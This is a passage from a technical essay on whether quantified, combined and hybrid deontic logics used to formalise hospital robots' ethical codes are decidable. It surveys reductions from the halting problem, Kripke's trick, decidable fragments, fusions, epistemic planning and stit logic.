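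A single first-order formula can describe M's whole run. Its individuals are numbers, which serve both as moments and as cells. Next(x, y) means that y comes directly after x, and x < y means that y comes somewhere after x. Head(t, c) means that the head scans cell c at moment t, Blank(t, c) and Stroke(t, c) describe what the cell holds, and Q₁(t) means that M is in state 1 at t. The formula, here called Run, joins these statements with "and":

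- There is a first number. At that moment M is in its starting state, its head is on the first cell, and all cells are blank.
- Every number has a next one. If Next(x, y), then x < y, and if x < y and y < z, then x < z.
- M follows its instructions. The one above becomes ∀t∀u∀c∀d((Q₁(t) ∧ Head(t, c) ∧ Blank(t, c) ∧ Next(t, u) ∧ Next(c, d)) → (Q₂(u) ∧ Head(u, d) ∧ Stroke(u, c))).
- Cells that the head is not scanning stay as they are. For strokes, this is ∀t∀u∀c∀d((Head(t, c) ∧ Next(t, u) ∧ (c < d ∨ d < c) ∧ Stroke(t, d)) → Stroke(u, d)).

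The formula Run → ∃t Halted(t) is valid exactly when M halts. If M halts after, say, 500 steps, every model of Run contains a first moment and the 500 that follow it, and the statements above fix M's state and the tape at each of them. Every model therefore contains a halting moment, so the formula is valid. If M never halts, the natural numbers together with M's actual run form a model of Run with no halting moment, so the formula is not valid. A program that decided validity could therefore decide whether any given machine halts, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

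The proof can use a much smaller vocabulary. Rybakov (2025), in *Recursive Inseparability of Classical Theories of a Binary Predicate and Non-Classical Logics*, represents a machine's run as a pattern of tiles on a grid and describes the pattern using one two-place predicate and three variables, without names or an equality sign.

### How SDL inherits the result

In quantified SDL, every possible world has its own individuals and is an ordinary first-order model. A formula without deontic operators is therefore valid in quantified SDL if it is valid in first-order logic. The converse also holds, because any first-order model becomes a model of SDL when treated as a single world that is its own ideal alternative. A procedure that decided validity in quantified SDL would therefore also decide it in first-order logic, which is impossible. The same reasoning applies to every deontic logic that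 agrees with first-order logic on formulas without deontic operators.

The same problem arises in proofs of permissibility. Suppose a code contains Run and ∃t Halted(t) → Pd, where d stands for "the robot opens the door". Then Pd follows from the code if and only if M halts. Nobody would write such a code for a hospital, and a designer might hope that realistic norms avoid the problem because they don't describe machines.

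Quantified SDL remains semidecidable. Rybakov and Shkatov (2021), in *Algorithmic Properties of First-Order Modal Logics of Linear Kripke Frames in Restricted Languages*, list it (as QD) among the logics that have a suitable set of axioms, so if an act is provably permissible, an exhaustive search will eventually find the proof. They also prove that another quantified modal logic, whose operator means "at every moment from now on" and whose moments are the natural numbers, is not semidecidable, even for formulas with only two variables, one one-place predicate and one sentence letter.

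### Kripke's reduction

Describing a machine takes at least one two-place predicate, so a designer might allow only one-place predicates, such as "x is in pain" and "x is sedated". This restriction makes first-order logic decidable. With three such predicates there are eight types of individual, and a formula without equality cannot distinguish two individuals of the same type. A satisfiable formula with k one-place predicates therefore has a model with at most 2ᵏ individuals, and a program can check all the models up to that size.

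Saul Kripke showed in 1962 that monadic first-order logic, in which every predicate applies to a single individual, becomes undecidable when a modality is added. *Variations on the Kripke Trick* (Rybakov and Shkatov, 2024) retells his proof and surveys later uses of it. The proof expresses a relation between two individuals through what is possible, or in deontic logic through what is permitted. Let A(x) mean that nurse x is on duty and B(y) that nurse y is on call. Then P(A(x) ∧ B(y)), "x may be on duty while y is on call", relates two nurses, even though each predicate applies to only one.

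Let φ be any first-order formula with no free variables whose only predicate is a two-place R, and let φ\* be the result of replacing each R(x, y) in φ with P(A(x) ∧ B(y)), for any variables x and y. Then φ is valid in first-order logic if and only if φ\* is valid in quantified SDL.

It is easy to show that if φ is valid, so is φ\*. In any model of SDL, the pairs of individuals for which P(A(x) ∧ B(y)) is true at a world w form a relation, and φ\* is true at w exactly when φ is true of that relation. If φ is valid, it is true of every relation, so φ\* is true at w.

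For the other direction, suppose φ is not valid. Then there is a relation R, on some set of individuals, of which φ is false. The following model of SDL makes φ\* false:

1. Start with a world w, and give every world in the model the same individuals.
2. For each pair (a, b) related by R, add an ideal alternative to w in which only a is on duty and only b is on call.
3. Add one more ideal alternative in which nobody is on duty or on call.
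4. Make each of these alternatives its own only ideal alternative.

P(A(a) ∧ B(b)) is true at w exactly when some ideal alternative has a on duty and b on call, and such an alternative exists exactly when R relates a to b. So φ\* is false at w, just as φ is false of R. The alternative from step 3 never makes P(A(a) ∧ B(b)) true, but it is needed when R relates no pairs, since SDL requires every world to have at least one ideal alternative. Each related pair needs its own alternative, because if one alternative had a and c on duty and b and d on call, a would also count as related to d.

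For example, let φ state that R is transitive: ∀x∀y∀z((R(x, y) ∧ R(y, z)) → R(x, z)). φ is false if Ann is related to Ben and Ben to Carla, but Ann is not related to Carla. The model then has three ideal alternatives. In the first, Ann is on duty and Ben is on call. In the second, Ben is on duty and Carla is on call. In the third, nobody is on duty or on call. So Ann may be on duty while Ben is on call, and Ben may be on duty while Carla is on call, but Ann may not be on duty while Carla is on call.

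Quantified SDL is undecidable even with only two one-place predicates, because first-order logic with one two-place predicate is undecidable. Limiting a code to realistic norms does not guarantee decidability, since the formulas φ\* only express permissions about a duty rota and never place one deontic operator inside another. The undecidability comes from the range of situations a code can leave open, which allows the permitted pairs to form any relation.

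Kripke's own countermodel has one world for each individual, and every world is an alternative to every other. Quantified S5 is the logic of models with this structure, so the proof covers all logics between first-order logic and quantified S5, including SDL with quantifiers. Rybakov and Shkatov credit George Hughes and Max Cresswell with observing that the proof needs only one world with infinitely many alternatives.

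Limiting the number of alternatives restores decidability for one-place predicates. If each world has at most n alternatives, only finitely many worlds matter to a given formula, and individuals that satisfy the same predicates in all of them are interchangeable. For a formula with two one-place predicates, no nested operators and at most two alternatives per world, the bound in Rybakov and Shkatov's survey is 3 worlds and 512 individuals. The argument also works for SDL, because a world at the edge of the model can serve as its own ideal alternative. But the limit has odd moral consequences. With at most two ideal alternatives, a moral code cannot permit each of three mutually exclusive treatments, because each would need a different alternative in which the patient receives it.

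### One predicate and two variables

A single one-place predicate is enough to make deontic logic with quantifiers undecidable. If A(x) means that nurse x is on duty, F(A(x) ∧ A(y)) means that x and y may not be on duty together. This relation is symmetric because the order of x and y makes no difference, and if each nurse may be on duty, no nurse stands in it to herself. First-order logic is already undecidable for relations of this kind, and Rybakov and Shkatov show that Kripke's method carries the result over to deontic logic. The countermodel has one ideal alternative for each pair of nurses who do not conflict, in which only those two are on duty, and one for each nurse, in which only she is on duty. These formulas use three variables and, again, no nested operators.

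First-order logic with only two variables is decidable, even with two-place predicates. But Roman Kontchakov, Agi Kurucz and Michael Zakharyaschev proved that most of the first-order modal logics people study are undecidable with two variables and an unlimited supply of one-place predicates. Rybakov and Shkatov (2018), in *Undecidability of First-Order Modal and Intuitionistic Logics*, showed that a single one-place predicate is enough. Their theorem explicitly includes QD, so it covers SDL's models, and it holds whether ideal alternatives must have the same individuals as the actual world or may have additional ones.

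Padmanabha, Ramanujam and Wang (2018), in *Bundled Fragments of First-Order Modal Logic*, explain why limiting the number of variables has so little effect. An operator such as O ranges over the alternatives to a world, so it acts as an extra quantifier whose variable isn't counted toward the limit.

The 2018 proof reduces many predicates to one, A, by replacing each original predicate with a pattern of A across a sequence of worlds. For example, A might hold of x, then fail at some alternative, then hold again at an alternative to that one. The number of changes determines which predicate the pattern represents. In deontic logic, this produces formulas about what it is permitted to permit, several layers deep. Ethical codes seldom contain such formulas, so this result is less relevant to realistic norms than Kripke's original reduction, even though it is mathematically stronger.

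### Wards of finite size

The proof that Run → ∃t Halted(t) fails for a machine that never halts uses infinitely many numbers, but a hospital has finitely many nurses and patients. Restricting a robot's reasoning to finite models helps if its designers know an upper limit on the number of individuals, because they can then replace the quantifiers with finite lists. If they know only that the number is finite, the restriction makes the problem worse in one respect.

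Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that truth in all finite models of first-order logic is not even semidecidable. A formula can describe a completed run of M, from start to halt, with finitely many moments and cells. The formula has a finite model exactly if M halts, so its negation is true in all finite models exactly if M runs forever, and no procedure can confirm that a machine runs forever in every case where it does. A program can list larger and larger finite models and stop when it finds a counterexample. Restricting attention to finite models therefore lets a program confirm every negative answer but not every positive one, and a robot needs the positive answers in order to act. Rybakov and Shkatov show that the same loss occurs in modal logics whose models can give a world any finite number of alternatives, as SDL's can.

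Suppose we only require a program to answer yes if a formula is valid in all models and no if it fails in some finite model, and let it give either answer if the formula fails only in infinite models. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out this program as well, and Rybakov extends the result to a wide range of modal logics with a single one-place predicate. For SDL, Kripke's reduction is enough, because the construction above turns a finite relation into a model with finitely many worlds and individuals. The undecidability of quantified SDL therefore doesn't depend on allowing infinite models.

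### Quantifying over states of affairs

Asimov's First Law, as Bringsjord and colleagues formalise it, also has a quantifier over states of affairs. In possible-worlds semantics, a state of affairs is the set of worlds where it obtains, and ∀p ranges over all sets of worlds. With both ∀p and quantifiers over individuals, the logic is no longer semidecidable, and a variant of the formula Run shows why.

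Suppose that, for each individual, it is permitted that A hold of that individual alone: ∀x P(A(x) ∧ ∀y(A(y) → y = x)). For any set of individuals, let p be the state of affairs that obtains in exactly those ideal alternatives where A holds of one member of the set and nothing else. Then x is in the set exactly when P(p ∧ A(x)) is true. Quantifying over states of affairs therefore amounts to quantifying over all sets of individuals. We can then state the principle of mathematical induction, which is that a set contains every number if it contains the first number and the next number after each of its members.

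Let Run⁺ be the conjunction of Run, this principle, the permission about A, and the statement that M is never in two states at once. In a model of Run⁺, every moment is finitely many steps from the start. If M never halts, it has not halted at any of these moments, so Run⁺ → ¬∃t Halted(t) is valid. If M does halt, its actual run is a counterexample. The formula is therefore valid exactly if M never halts. If validity were semidecidable in this language, one could solve the halting problem by running M and the semidecision procedure side by side until one of them stops.

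"Propositional quantifiers in modal logic", a 1970 paper by the philosopher Kit Fine, studies quantifiers that range over states of affairs, in logics without individuals. Propositional S5 remains decidable with these quantifiers. In several weaker logics, including K (SDL without axiom D), T and S4, they make validity as hard as in full second-order logic, where it is not semidecidable. The same is true of SDL, because one can turn any model of K into a model of SDL by giving each world that lacks alternatives a dummy alternative, and then rewrite the formula so that its operators ignore the dummies.

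Bringsjord and colleagues recommend encoding states of affairs as terms of first-order logic, which keeps the language semidecidable. The encoding therefore cannot capture the full meaning of ∀p over all sets of worlds, since otherwise validity in the richer language would be semidecidable too. This loss may be acceptable for the First Law, because the law needs to cover the injuries that its designers and robots can describe, not arbitrary sets of worlds.

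### Fragments that remain decidable

Frank Wolter and Michael Zakharyaschev, quoted in *Two Variable Fragment of Term Modal Logic* (Padmanabha and Ramanujam, 2019), trace all the undecidability proofs for modal predicate logics to formulas such as P(A(x) ∧ B(y)), in which the operator applies to a formula with more than one free variable. The best-known decidable fragments all restrict such formulas.

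| Fragment | Restriction | A norm it can state | A norm it cannot state |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-variable | x is the only variable, though several quantifiers may use it | Every patient in pain ought to get relief: ∀x(InPain(x) → O Relieved(x)) | Every patient ought to have someone attending her: ∀x(Patient(x) → O∃y Attends(y, x)) |
| Monodic | an operator applies only to formulas with at most one free variable | Every patient ought to have someone attending her: ∀x(Patient(x) → O∃y Attends(y, x)) | Whoever owes someone money ought to repay her: ∀x∀y(Owes(x, y) → O Repays(x, y)) |
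| Bundled | every quantifier comes joined to an operator, as in ∃xO | A particular nurse ought to stay: ∃xO Stays(x) | It ought to be that some nurse or other stays: O∃x Stays(x) |

Much of the research on these fragments concerns K, in which worlds need not have alternatives. The decidability results carry over to SDL because all three fragments can express the requirement that every world a formula's nested operators can reach has an alternative. Adding this requirement to the formula reduces the SDL problem to one in K, since any worlds further out can serve as their own alternatives.

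The one-variable fragment also remains decidable when counting quantifiers are added. *Decidable Fragments of First-Order Modal Logics with Counting Quantifiers over Varying Domains* (Hampson, 2018) adds quantifiers such as "there are at most two x", so a designer could write that there ought to be at most two visitors in the room. Hampson proves that any satisfiable formula of this language has a model at most exponentially larger than the formula, so a program can test satisfiability by searching all models up to that size. If all worlds must have the same individuals, satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete with or without counting. A code that needs belief or time as well as duty would have to combine several such logics, which raises further problems.

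The monodic fragment can use two-place predicates and more variables. Its restriction alone does not ensure decidability, because it allows every formula without operators, including Run. Designers have to combine it with a decidable fragment of first-order logic, such as the formulas with two variables or those with only one-place predicates. Wolter and Zakharyaschev proved that both combinations are decidable for K and several other logics. Rybakov and Shkatov report that the monodic restriction also restores decidability in QD for formulas with two variables and a single one-place predicate. But a decidable first-order part is not always enough. Two-variable logic with counting is decidable without the modality, but *Fusions of One-Variable First-Order Modal Logics* (2026) describes a class of models for which the monodic fragment built on it is undecidable. The one-variable logic with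 equality is decidable for the same class.

The monodic restriction excludes the norm about debts. Moving O to the front makes the norm monodic: O∀x∀y(Owes(x, y) → Repays(x, y)). But this has the same defect as O(f → d), the rendering of the norm that the doctor should hear of a fever. If Ann owes Ben money she ought never to have borrowed, the formula doesn't imply that she ought to repay him. Promises, loans and assignments all create duties of one particular person towards another, and the monodic fragment cannot express general norms about such duties.

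For a small team of known robots, the designers can avoid this by naming the robot in the predicate. The formula ∀x(AssignedToR2(x) → O AttendedByR2(x)) has a single variable and still covers patients who have not yet arrived. Each robot needs its own formula, so the method fails for norms about robots that nobody has listed.

Bundled fragments come from the logic of knowledge, where ∃x combines naturally with "I know that" to express knowing who did something. Padmanabha and colleagues show that satisfiability for formulas built with ∃xO and its counterpart ∀xP is decidable and PSPACE-complete, with no limit on the number of variables or the number of places in a predicate. Adding ∀xO preserves this result if alternatives may have additional individuals. If all worlds must have the same individuals, ∀xO is undecidable even with one-place predicates, because Kripke's method works again.

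Bundling has a more serious drawback for ethical codes than its inability to express O∃x Stays(x). In a bundle, the operator moves evaluation to an alternative as soon as the quantifier has picked an individual, so no bundled sentence can pick out the patients who are in pain in the actual world and impose a duty towards them. The formula ∀x(InPain(x) → O Relieved(x)) is not bundled, and the nearest bundled formula, ∀xO(InPain(x) → Relieved(x)), concerns patients who are in pain in the ideal alternatives. Bundled formulas can state unconditional duties and permissions, but most norms in a hospital's code depend on the patient's condition.

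Term modal logic can state the norm about debts in a decidable fragment. Its operators carry a variable for an agent, so Oₓ can mean "x ought to see to it that", and each agent has a separate set of ideal alternatives. The norm becomes ∀x∀y(Owes(x, y) → OₓRepays(x, y)). Padmanabha and Ramanujam prove that this logic is decidable when formulas have only two variables and no names or equality sign. They say it differs from ordinary modal logic in this respect because every operator has an agent. A third variable z would allow ∀zO_z, which acts as an operator without an agent, and the logic is then undecidable. A norm about three people, such as "whoever promises someone to look after a third person ought to do so", is therefore outside the decidable fragment.

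## Combining modalities and naming situations

A norm such as "the night robot ought to know by midnight whether the pump is leaking" combines duty, knowledge and time. Bringsjord and colleagues expected to need such mixtures, which they called "hybrid modal and deontic logics". Here "hybrid" most naturally means combining several kinds of modality. Logicians also use the word for modal languages that can refer to particular situations. *The Computational Complexity of Hybrid Temporal Logics* (Areces, Blackburn and Marx, 2000) credits these languages to Arthur Prior, the inventor of tense logic, who needed a way to refer to specific times. "Combined modal logic" is a clearer name for a logic with several modalities, because it leaves "hybrid logic" for languages that name situations.

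### Fusion

The simplest way to combine two logics is their fusion, which has the axioms and rules of both and no others. An example is the fusion of SDL, with its operator O, and S5, the usual logic of knowledge, with an operator K for "the robot knows that". In S5, whatever the robot knows is true, and the robot always knows whether it knows something. Formulas of the fusion can mix the operators, as in OKl, "the robot ought to know that the pump is leaking", but no axiom links them. In a model, every world has a set of ideal alternatives and a set of worlds that the robot cannot tell apart from it, and no condition relates the two sets.

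If two propositional modal logics are decidable, so is their fusion, because a program can work on one modality at a time. Suppose it has to test whether OKl ∧ P¬l is satisfiable:

1. It replaces Kl with a new letter k. The result, Ok ∧ P¬l, is satisfiable in SDL, in a model with an ideal alternative where k is true and l is false.
2. It checks in S5 whether a world can fit that description. Kl and ¬l cannot both be true, so the program excludes such worlds by adding O(k → l).
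3. It tests Ok ∧ P¬l ∧ O(k → l) in SDL and finds that this is not satisfiable.

So OKl ∧ P¬l is not satisfiable either, which makes OKl → Ol valid. This is the unwelcome inference from a duty to know about a leak to a duty that there be a leak. A designer who uses a fusion can still decide every question, but the answers will reflect any oddities in the component logics.

In a longer formula, the description of a world may also contain O inside K. The program then applies the same method to that description. The operators alternate less often there, so the process eventually ends. If the program finds no conflict, a model exists. One can build it by attaching to each world of a duty model a separate knowledge model that fits the world's description, then attaching duty models to the new worlds, and so on. Each new piece shares only one world with the rest, so it cannot break the other logic's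 conditions. *Fusions of One-Variable First-Order Modal Logics* uses a version of this construction, known as a cactus model.

Fusion can still raise the complexity of satisfiability. When S5 is used as a logic of knowledge, satisfiability is NP-complete with one agent but PSPACE-complete with two, although the two-agent logic is just the fusion of two copies of S5.

### Linking axioms and the grid

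Designers may want axioms that connect the modalities. Let ○p mean that p is true at the next moment. The axiom K○p → ○Kp holds for agents that have a clock and forget nothing. If such a robot knows that the pump will be off at the next moment, then at the next moment it will know that the pump is off. The converse, ○Kp → K○p, holds for agents that have a clock and never learn anything new. If both axioms hold, K and ○ commute.

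Two modalities commute in a model when any world reachable by a step of one kind followed by a step of the other is also reachable by taking the steps in the opposite order. The steps then form the sides of squares. If steps of both kinds can continue forever, the squares can join into a grid large enough to represent a whole run of a Turing machine, with moments in one direction and tape cells in the other.

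Let M be a machine that starts on a blank tape, as in the proof for first-order logic. Each world now represents one cell at one moment, and has exactly one next moment and one next cell. Besides ○p, the language has □p ("p now and at all later moments"), ▷p ("p in the next cell to the right") and ▶p ("p in this cell and all cells to its right"). The linking axiom is ○▷p ↔ ▷○p. Q₁ means that the head is at this cell and M is in state 1, and Head means that the head is at this cell in some state or other. The formula Grid joins these statements with "and":

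- Q₁ ∧ ▶Blank. At the start, the head is at the first cell, M is in state 1 and the tape is blank.
- □▶((Q₁ ∧ Blank) → ○(Stroke ∧ ▷Q₂)). M follows its instruction to write a stroke, move right and go into state 2. Every other instruction has a similar formula.
- □▶((Stroke ∧ ¬Head) → ○Stroke), and the same for Blank. Cells that the head is not scanning stay as they are.
- □▶(Head → ▷▶¬Head). The head scans only one cell at a time.

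The formula Grid → ¬□▶¬Halted is valid exactly when M halts, for the same reasons as before. So no procedure can decide this logic, even though it has no quantifiers and each of its component logics is decidable.

The proof depends on the linking axiom. The third statement copies a stroke from a cell to the same cell at the next moment. For the copies to form a tape, the world to the right of a copy must be the next moment of the cell to the right of the original, and the axiom guarantees this. In a fusion, that world could have no connection to the earlier tape, so later rows would not have to resemble earlier ones.

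A product of two logics has the grid by construction, because its worlds are pairs and each modality changes only one member of the pair. The modalities therefore always commute. Logics of what groups of agents bring about also have this structure. Some products are undecidable, but the product of K with itself is decidable because a formula with n nested operators concerns only worlds within n steps of the start, so it cannot describe a run of unknown length.

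For duty and time, there is also a moral reason not to add such links. In every ideal alternative, R2 gives the dose on time and has nothing to apologise for at the next moment, so O○¬a holds, where a stands for "R2 apologises". If R2 misses the dose, it ought to apologise at the next moment, so ○Oa holds. The axiom O○p → ○Op would turn O○¬a into ○O¬a, which contradicts ○Oa by axiom D. The converse axiom also fails, since it would turn ○Oa into O○a, which contradicts O○¬a.

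A designer can still connect duty and time for particular duties. With d for "R2 gives the dose", the formula □((Od ∧ ¬d) → ○Od) means that whenever the dose is due and R2 does not give it, the dose is still due at the next moment. The decision procedure for the fusion can handle this because it is a single formula of the code, not an axiom that applies to every sentence.

### Agents that remember

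In the late 1980s, Joseph Halpern and Moshe Vardi studied how links between knowledge and time affect the computational complexity of reasoning in 96 logics. *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, by Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi, reviews these logics and gives axioms for those with linear time. A model is a set of runs, each of which assigns every agent a local state at moments 0, 1, 2 and so on. An agent knows p when p is true at every point, in any run, where the agent has the same local state as it does now. Some of the languages also have an operator for common knowledge, which holds when everyone knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

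The logics make different assumptions about the agents. With perfect recall, an agent's local state encodes everything it has been through. If agents do not learn, an agent that cannot rule out a run now will never be able to. The agents may also share a clock, and all runs may begin in the same state. The table shows how hard it is to decide validity in the linear-time versions of these logics.

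| Assumptions | One agent | Several agents | Several agents, with common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither perfect recall nor absence of learning | PSPACE | PSPACE | EXPTIME |
| Perfect recall | double-exponential time | nonelementary time | not semidecidable |
| No learning, runs may begin differently | exponential memory | nonelementary memory | not semidecidable |
| No learning, same beginning, no clock | exponential memory | not semidecidable | not semidecidable |
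| No learning, same beginning, shared clock | exponential memory | exponential memory | exponential memory |

A nonelementary bound exceeds every tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) of fixed height. Here the height of the tower grows with the number of times a formula switches between agents, as in "R1 knows that R2 knows that R1 knows". The complexity in the last row is lower because its assumptions imply that all agents always know the same things, so reasoning about several agents is no harder than reasoning about one.

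The grid explains why a second agent makes such a difference. One agent's knowledge operator covers every situation the agent cannot tell apart from the present one, and cannot single out any of them as the next tape cell. With two agents, situations can form a chain in which R1 cannot tell the first from the second, R2 cannot tell the second from the third, and so on, and these situations can serve as cells. An ordinary formula can follow the chain for only as many steps as it has nested operators, but common knowledge covers the whole chain, as ▶ covers the whole tape.

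Perfect recall seems a natural assumption for robots that keep complete logs. A code might well also refer to common knowledge, for example by saying that two robots should start moving a patient only when it is common knowledge between them that the lift is free. But with both perfect recall and common knowledge, the logic is not even semidecidable, so the translation into first-order logic that Bringsjord and colleagues planned would have to be incomplete here, as it is for quantifiers over states of affairs.

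A designer can avoid the problem by dropping perfect recall. As Halpern and colleagues note, perfect recall generally requires an unlimited number of local states, which no robot with finite memory has. Without perfect recall, validity for several agents with common knowledge is in EXPTIME, but K○p → ○Kp is no longer an axiom, so the designer has to state separately which facts the robot will remember.

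### Plans that change what people know

A robot also has to find actions that fulfil its duties, and some duties concern what people will know. Suppose a patient and her brother have each asked to hear her diagnosis in private. The robot needs a sequence of actions after which both know the diagnosis and neither knows that the other does. Aucher and Bolander give an abstract version of this task as their example in *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning* (2013). An easy solution is to tell each of them privately, one after the other.

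In their framework, a planning task consists of a finite model of what the agents know or believe, a finite set of actions and a goal formula. An action is a set of possible events, each with a precondition, together with a list of the events that each agent considers possible during the action. When the robot tells the patient, she is aware of it, but her brother thinks nothing is happening. The updated model has one world for every pair of an old world and an event whose precondition is true in that world.

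If an old world meets the preconditions of two events, it appears twice in the updated model, so a model can grow with each action. Aucher and Bolander use this growth to simulate two-counter machines, which are simple computers whose instructions can add one to a counter, subtract one from it unless it is zero, or jump to another instruction. A chain of n + 1 worlds represents the number n, and three such chains record the current instruction and the two counters. Each action in the task carries out one kind of step, and the goal is for the machine to reach its halting instruction. A plan exists exactly when the machine halts, and the halting problem for two-counter machines is undecidable.

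An earlier proof, from 2011, used three agents and actions that change facts. Aucher and Bolander need only actions that change beliefs. They prove that planning with two or more agents is undecidable for every logic of belief or knowledge between K and S5. With one agent, planning is undecidable for K and S4 but decidable for S5 and K45. In K45, agents have full insight into their own beliefs but may be mistaken about the world. In S5 and K45, every formula about a single agent is equivalent to one without nested operators, so only finitely many essentially different models can arise.

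The difficulty comes from the unlimited length of plans, not from the logic of several agents' knowledge, which is a fusion and is decidable. A program can check a proposed plan in finite time by updating the model step by step and evaluating the goal at the end. It can also search all plans up to a fixed length in finite time. Later work showed that whether a plan of any length exists is decidable when preconditions may mention only plain facts and not beliefs, as in the diagnosis example.

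### Individuals in combined logics

The norm "everyone the robot knows to be in pain ought to get relief", ∀x(K InPain(x) → O Relieved(x)), combines two modalities with one variable. One-variable deontic logic is decidable, but the theorem about propositional fusions does not cover this norm, because the logics of duty and knowledge share the quantifier. In the one-variable fragment, ∀x behaves like an S5 operator that ranges over individuals, and it interacts with every modality. For O, the formula O∀xA(x) → ∀xOA(x) holds, and its converse also holds when all worlds have the same individuals.

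*Fusions of One-Variable First-Order Modal Logics* proves that one-variable logics still stay decidable under fusion, provided the language has no equality sign. A description of a world now has to list which combinations of properties its individuals have. To attach a knowledge model to a world of a duty model, one must also match the individuals in the two. If the duty model's world has three nurses of a certain description and the knowledge model has five, one can add copies of the nurses until the numbers agree, because no formula without equality distinguishes a nurse from her copy.

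If the language has both equality and non-rigid constants, formulas can detect the copies. Non-rigid constants are names, such as "the nurse in charge", that may refer to different people in different worlds. Decidability can then fail. The proof uses the operator "p is true everywhere else", which von Wright studied outside deontic logic. One version of the operator's logic allows it to reach infinitely many worlds, while another allows only finitely many. Each version is decidable with one variable, equality and non-rigid constants, but their fusion is not.

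The reason is that the fusion can express arithmetic. The number of people with a property A represents the value of a variable in an equation. One formula requires each world in a finite group to have a different nurse in charge, and the people with A to be exactly these nurses. The number of people with A then equals the number of worlds in the group. Further formulas use this method to copy numbers, and can thereby require one number to be the sum or the product of two others. For any polynomial equation, there is thus a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the equation has a solution in positive whole numbers, and no procedure can decide for every equation whether such a solution exists.

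Even with equality, fusions of several copies of K, or of several copies of S5, stay decidable when the question is what follows from premises about the actual world. The premises may instead have to hold at every world, for instance because a designer treats the code as a law in force in every alternative. With equality and non-rigid constants, the question is then undecidable for every fusion in which all worlds have the same individuals and each modality can lead from one world to a different one. SDL with knowledge meets these conditions. A designer whose code mentions the nurse in charge therefore has a reason to state its norms as premises about the actual world, and to say which of them also hold in the alternatives.

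Without equality, reasoning from premises that hold at every world stays decidable. But some conclusions that do not follow from the premises have only infinite counterexamples, which a program that searches only finite models would never find.

### Names for situations

A hybrid language in the strict sense adds nominals to a modal logic. A nominal is a sentence letter that is true at exactly one world and so names that world. The operator @ refers back to a named world. The sentence @ᵢp is true if and only if p is true at the world named i, regardless of where @ᵢp is evaluated. If i names the situation on the ward at the evening handover, @ᵢ(¬m ∧ Om) means that the patient did not have her pain medication then and ought to have had it.

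In a logic of time, worlds are moments, so a nominal can name midnight. Nominals are less useful for deadlines in a logic that combines duty and time, because each ideal alternative has its own course of events, and so its own midnight, and a nominal can name only one of them. An ordinary propositional letter for "it is midnight" can be true once in each course of events, if the designer adds formulas that require this.

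The binder ↓ names the world at which one evaluates a formula. In ↓x.φ, x is a temporary name for that world throughout φ. A code can use the binder to compare the actual situation with the ideal, but some comparisons can be made without it. Let h stand for "someone helps the patient". Then ↓x.O(h → @ₓh) means that in every ideal alternative, someone helps her only if someone actually does. Since @ₓh refers to the starting world, it has the same truth value in every alternative. The conditional therefore holds in all of them if h is true at the starting world, and otherwise only in those where nobody helps. This makes the formula equivalent to h ∨ O¬h, which belongs to SDL. In propositional logics, the same division into cases eliminates ↓ whenever x occurs only in the form @ₓ in front of a formula without x.

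The binder does add something when x stands on its own, as in ↓x.O(Px). This formula is true at a world when that world is an ideal alternative of each of its ideal alternatives, that is, when the present situation ought to be permissible. No SDL formula is equivalent to it. Suppose the only ideal alternative of w is w itself, the only ideal alternative of u is another world v, and the only ideal alternative of v is v. If every sentence letter has the same truth value at all three worlds, SDL formulas cannot distinguish w from u, but ↓x.O(Px) is true at w and false at u. The simpler formula ↓x.¬Px also distinguishes them. It means that the present situation is not one of its own ideal alternatives, so we can use a single formula to say that something has gone wrong without specifying what.

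Areces, Blackburn and Marx (1999), in *A Road-map on Complexity for Hybrid Logics*, prove that adding nominals and @ to K leaves satisfiability PSPACE-complete, even with several modalities. In tense logic, which has operators for both past and future, adding a single nominal raises the complexity from PSPACE to EXPTIME. *Hybrid Logics on Linear Structures* shows, however, that satisfiability with nominals, @ and both tenses is only NP-complete if time is linear.

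Adding ↓ to K makes it undecidable, and the same is true of SDL. The grid shows how a binder can have this effect. In a fusion of the logics of moments and cells, one can write

□▶↓x.○▷↓y.@ₓ▷○y.

In this formula, x names a cell at some moment, and y names the world reached from x by moving one step ahead in time and then one cell to the right. The formula requires that taking these steps in the opposite order also leads from x to y, so the steps commute along the whole tape and at all moments. Together with Grid, it describes the machine's run in a fusion, where no axiom links the modalities.

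Restrictions on the models can restore decidability. *Complexity of Hybrid Logics over Transitive Frames* (Mundhenk, Schneider and colleagues, 2008) shows that satisfiability for the logic with ↓ but without @ is NEXPTIME-complete when every alternative to an alternative of a world is also an alternative of that world. In a deontic logic, this condition corresponds to the axiom Op → OOp, which makes every obligation itself obligatory. When time is linear, the logic with ↓ is decidable but nonelementary.

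ten Cate and Franceschet (2005), in *On the complexity of hybrid logics with binders*, also restrict the formulas. Once all negations stand directly in front of letters and names, they exclude formulas in which a necessity-like operator such as O governs a binder that itself governs another such operator. The logic with @ and ↓ is then decidable. A code may still contain ↓x.O(Px) as a premise about the actual world, but not O↓x.O(Px), which would require every ideal alternative to have the same property. The formula that forces a grid has the excluded form, with □ and ▶ in front of the binder and further operators behind it.

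Even model checking, which takes only polynomial time in SDL, is PSPACE-complete in the full language with @ and ↓.

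## Obligations of individual agents and of groups

When two agents choose at the same time, their options form a grid. Suppose robots R1 and R2 stand on either side of a patient's bed, and the patient needs to get onto a stretcher. Each robot can lift or wait.

| | R2 lifts | R2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| R1 lifts | w₁: she reaches the stretcher | w₂: R1 lifts alone |
| R1 waits | w₃: R2 lifts alone | w₄: she stays in bed |

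In stit logic, this table is a single moment with four worlds. The rows are R1's cells and the columns are R2's. [1]p ("R1 sees to it that p") is true at a world when p holds throughout that world's row, and [2]p is true when p holds throughout its column. At w₁, R1 sees to it that R1 lifts, but not that the patient reaches the stretcher, because the patient does not reach it at w₂, which is in the same row. Every row meets every column because the agents' choices are independent. A row and a column may share several worlds if the outcome also depends on chance.

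Independence limits how far one robot can determine what another does. From any world, one can reach every other world by moving along the row and then along a column. So [1][2]p, "R1 sees to it that R2 sees to it that p", is true exactly when p is true in all the worlds of the moment, which stit logicians call p being settled and write □p. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard, 2007) uses this equivalence to define □ in terms of two agents' operators. It also discusses a stricter operator, deliberative stit, on which agents see to p only if p is not already settled. In that sense, no agent ever sees to it that another agent sees to something. A code that requires R1 to see to it that R2 gives the medication therefore requires something impossible, unless it means that R1 should do something beforehand.

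### Comparing an agent's options

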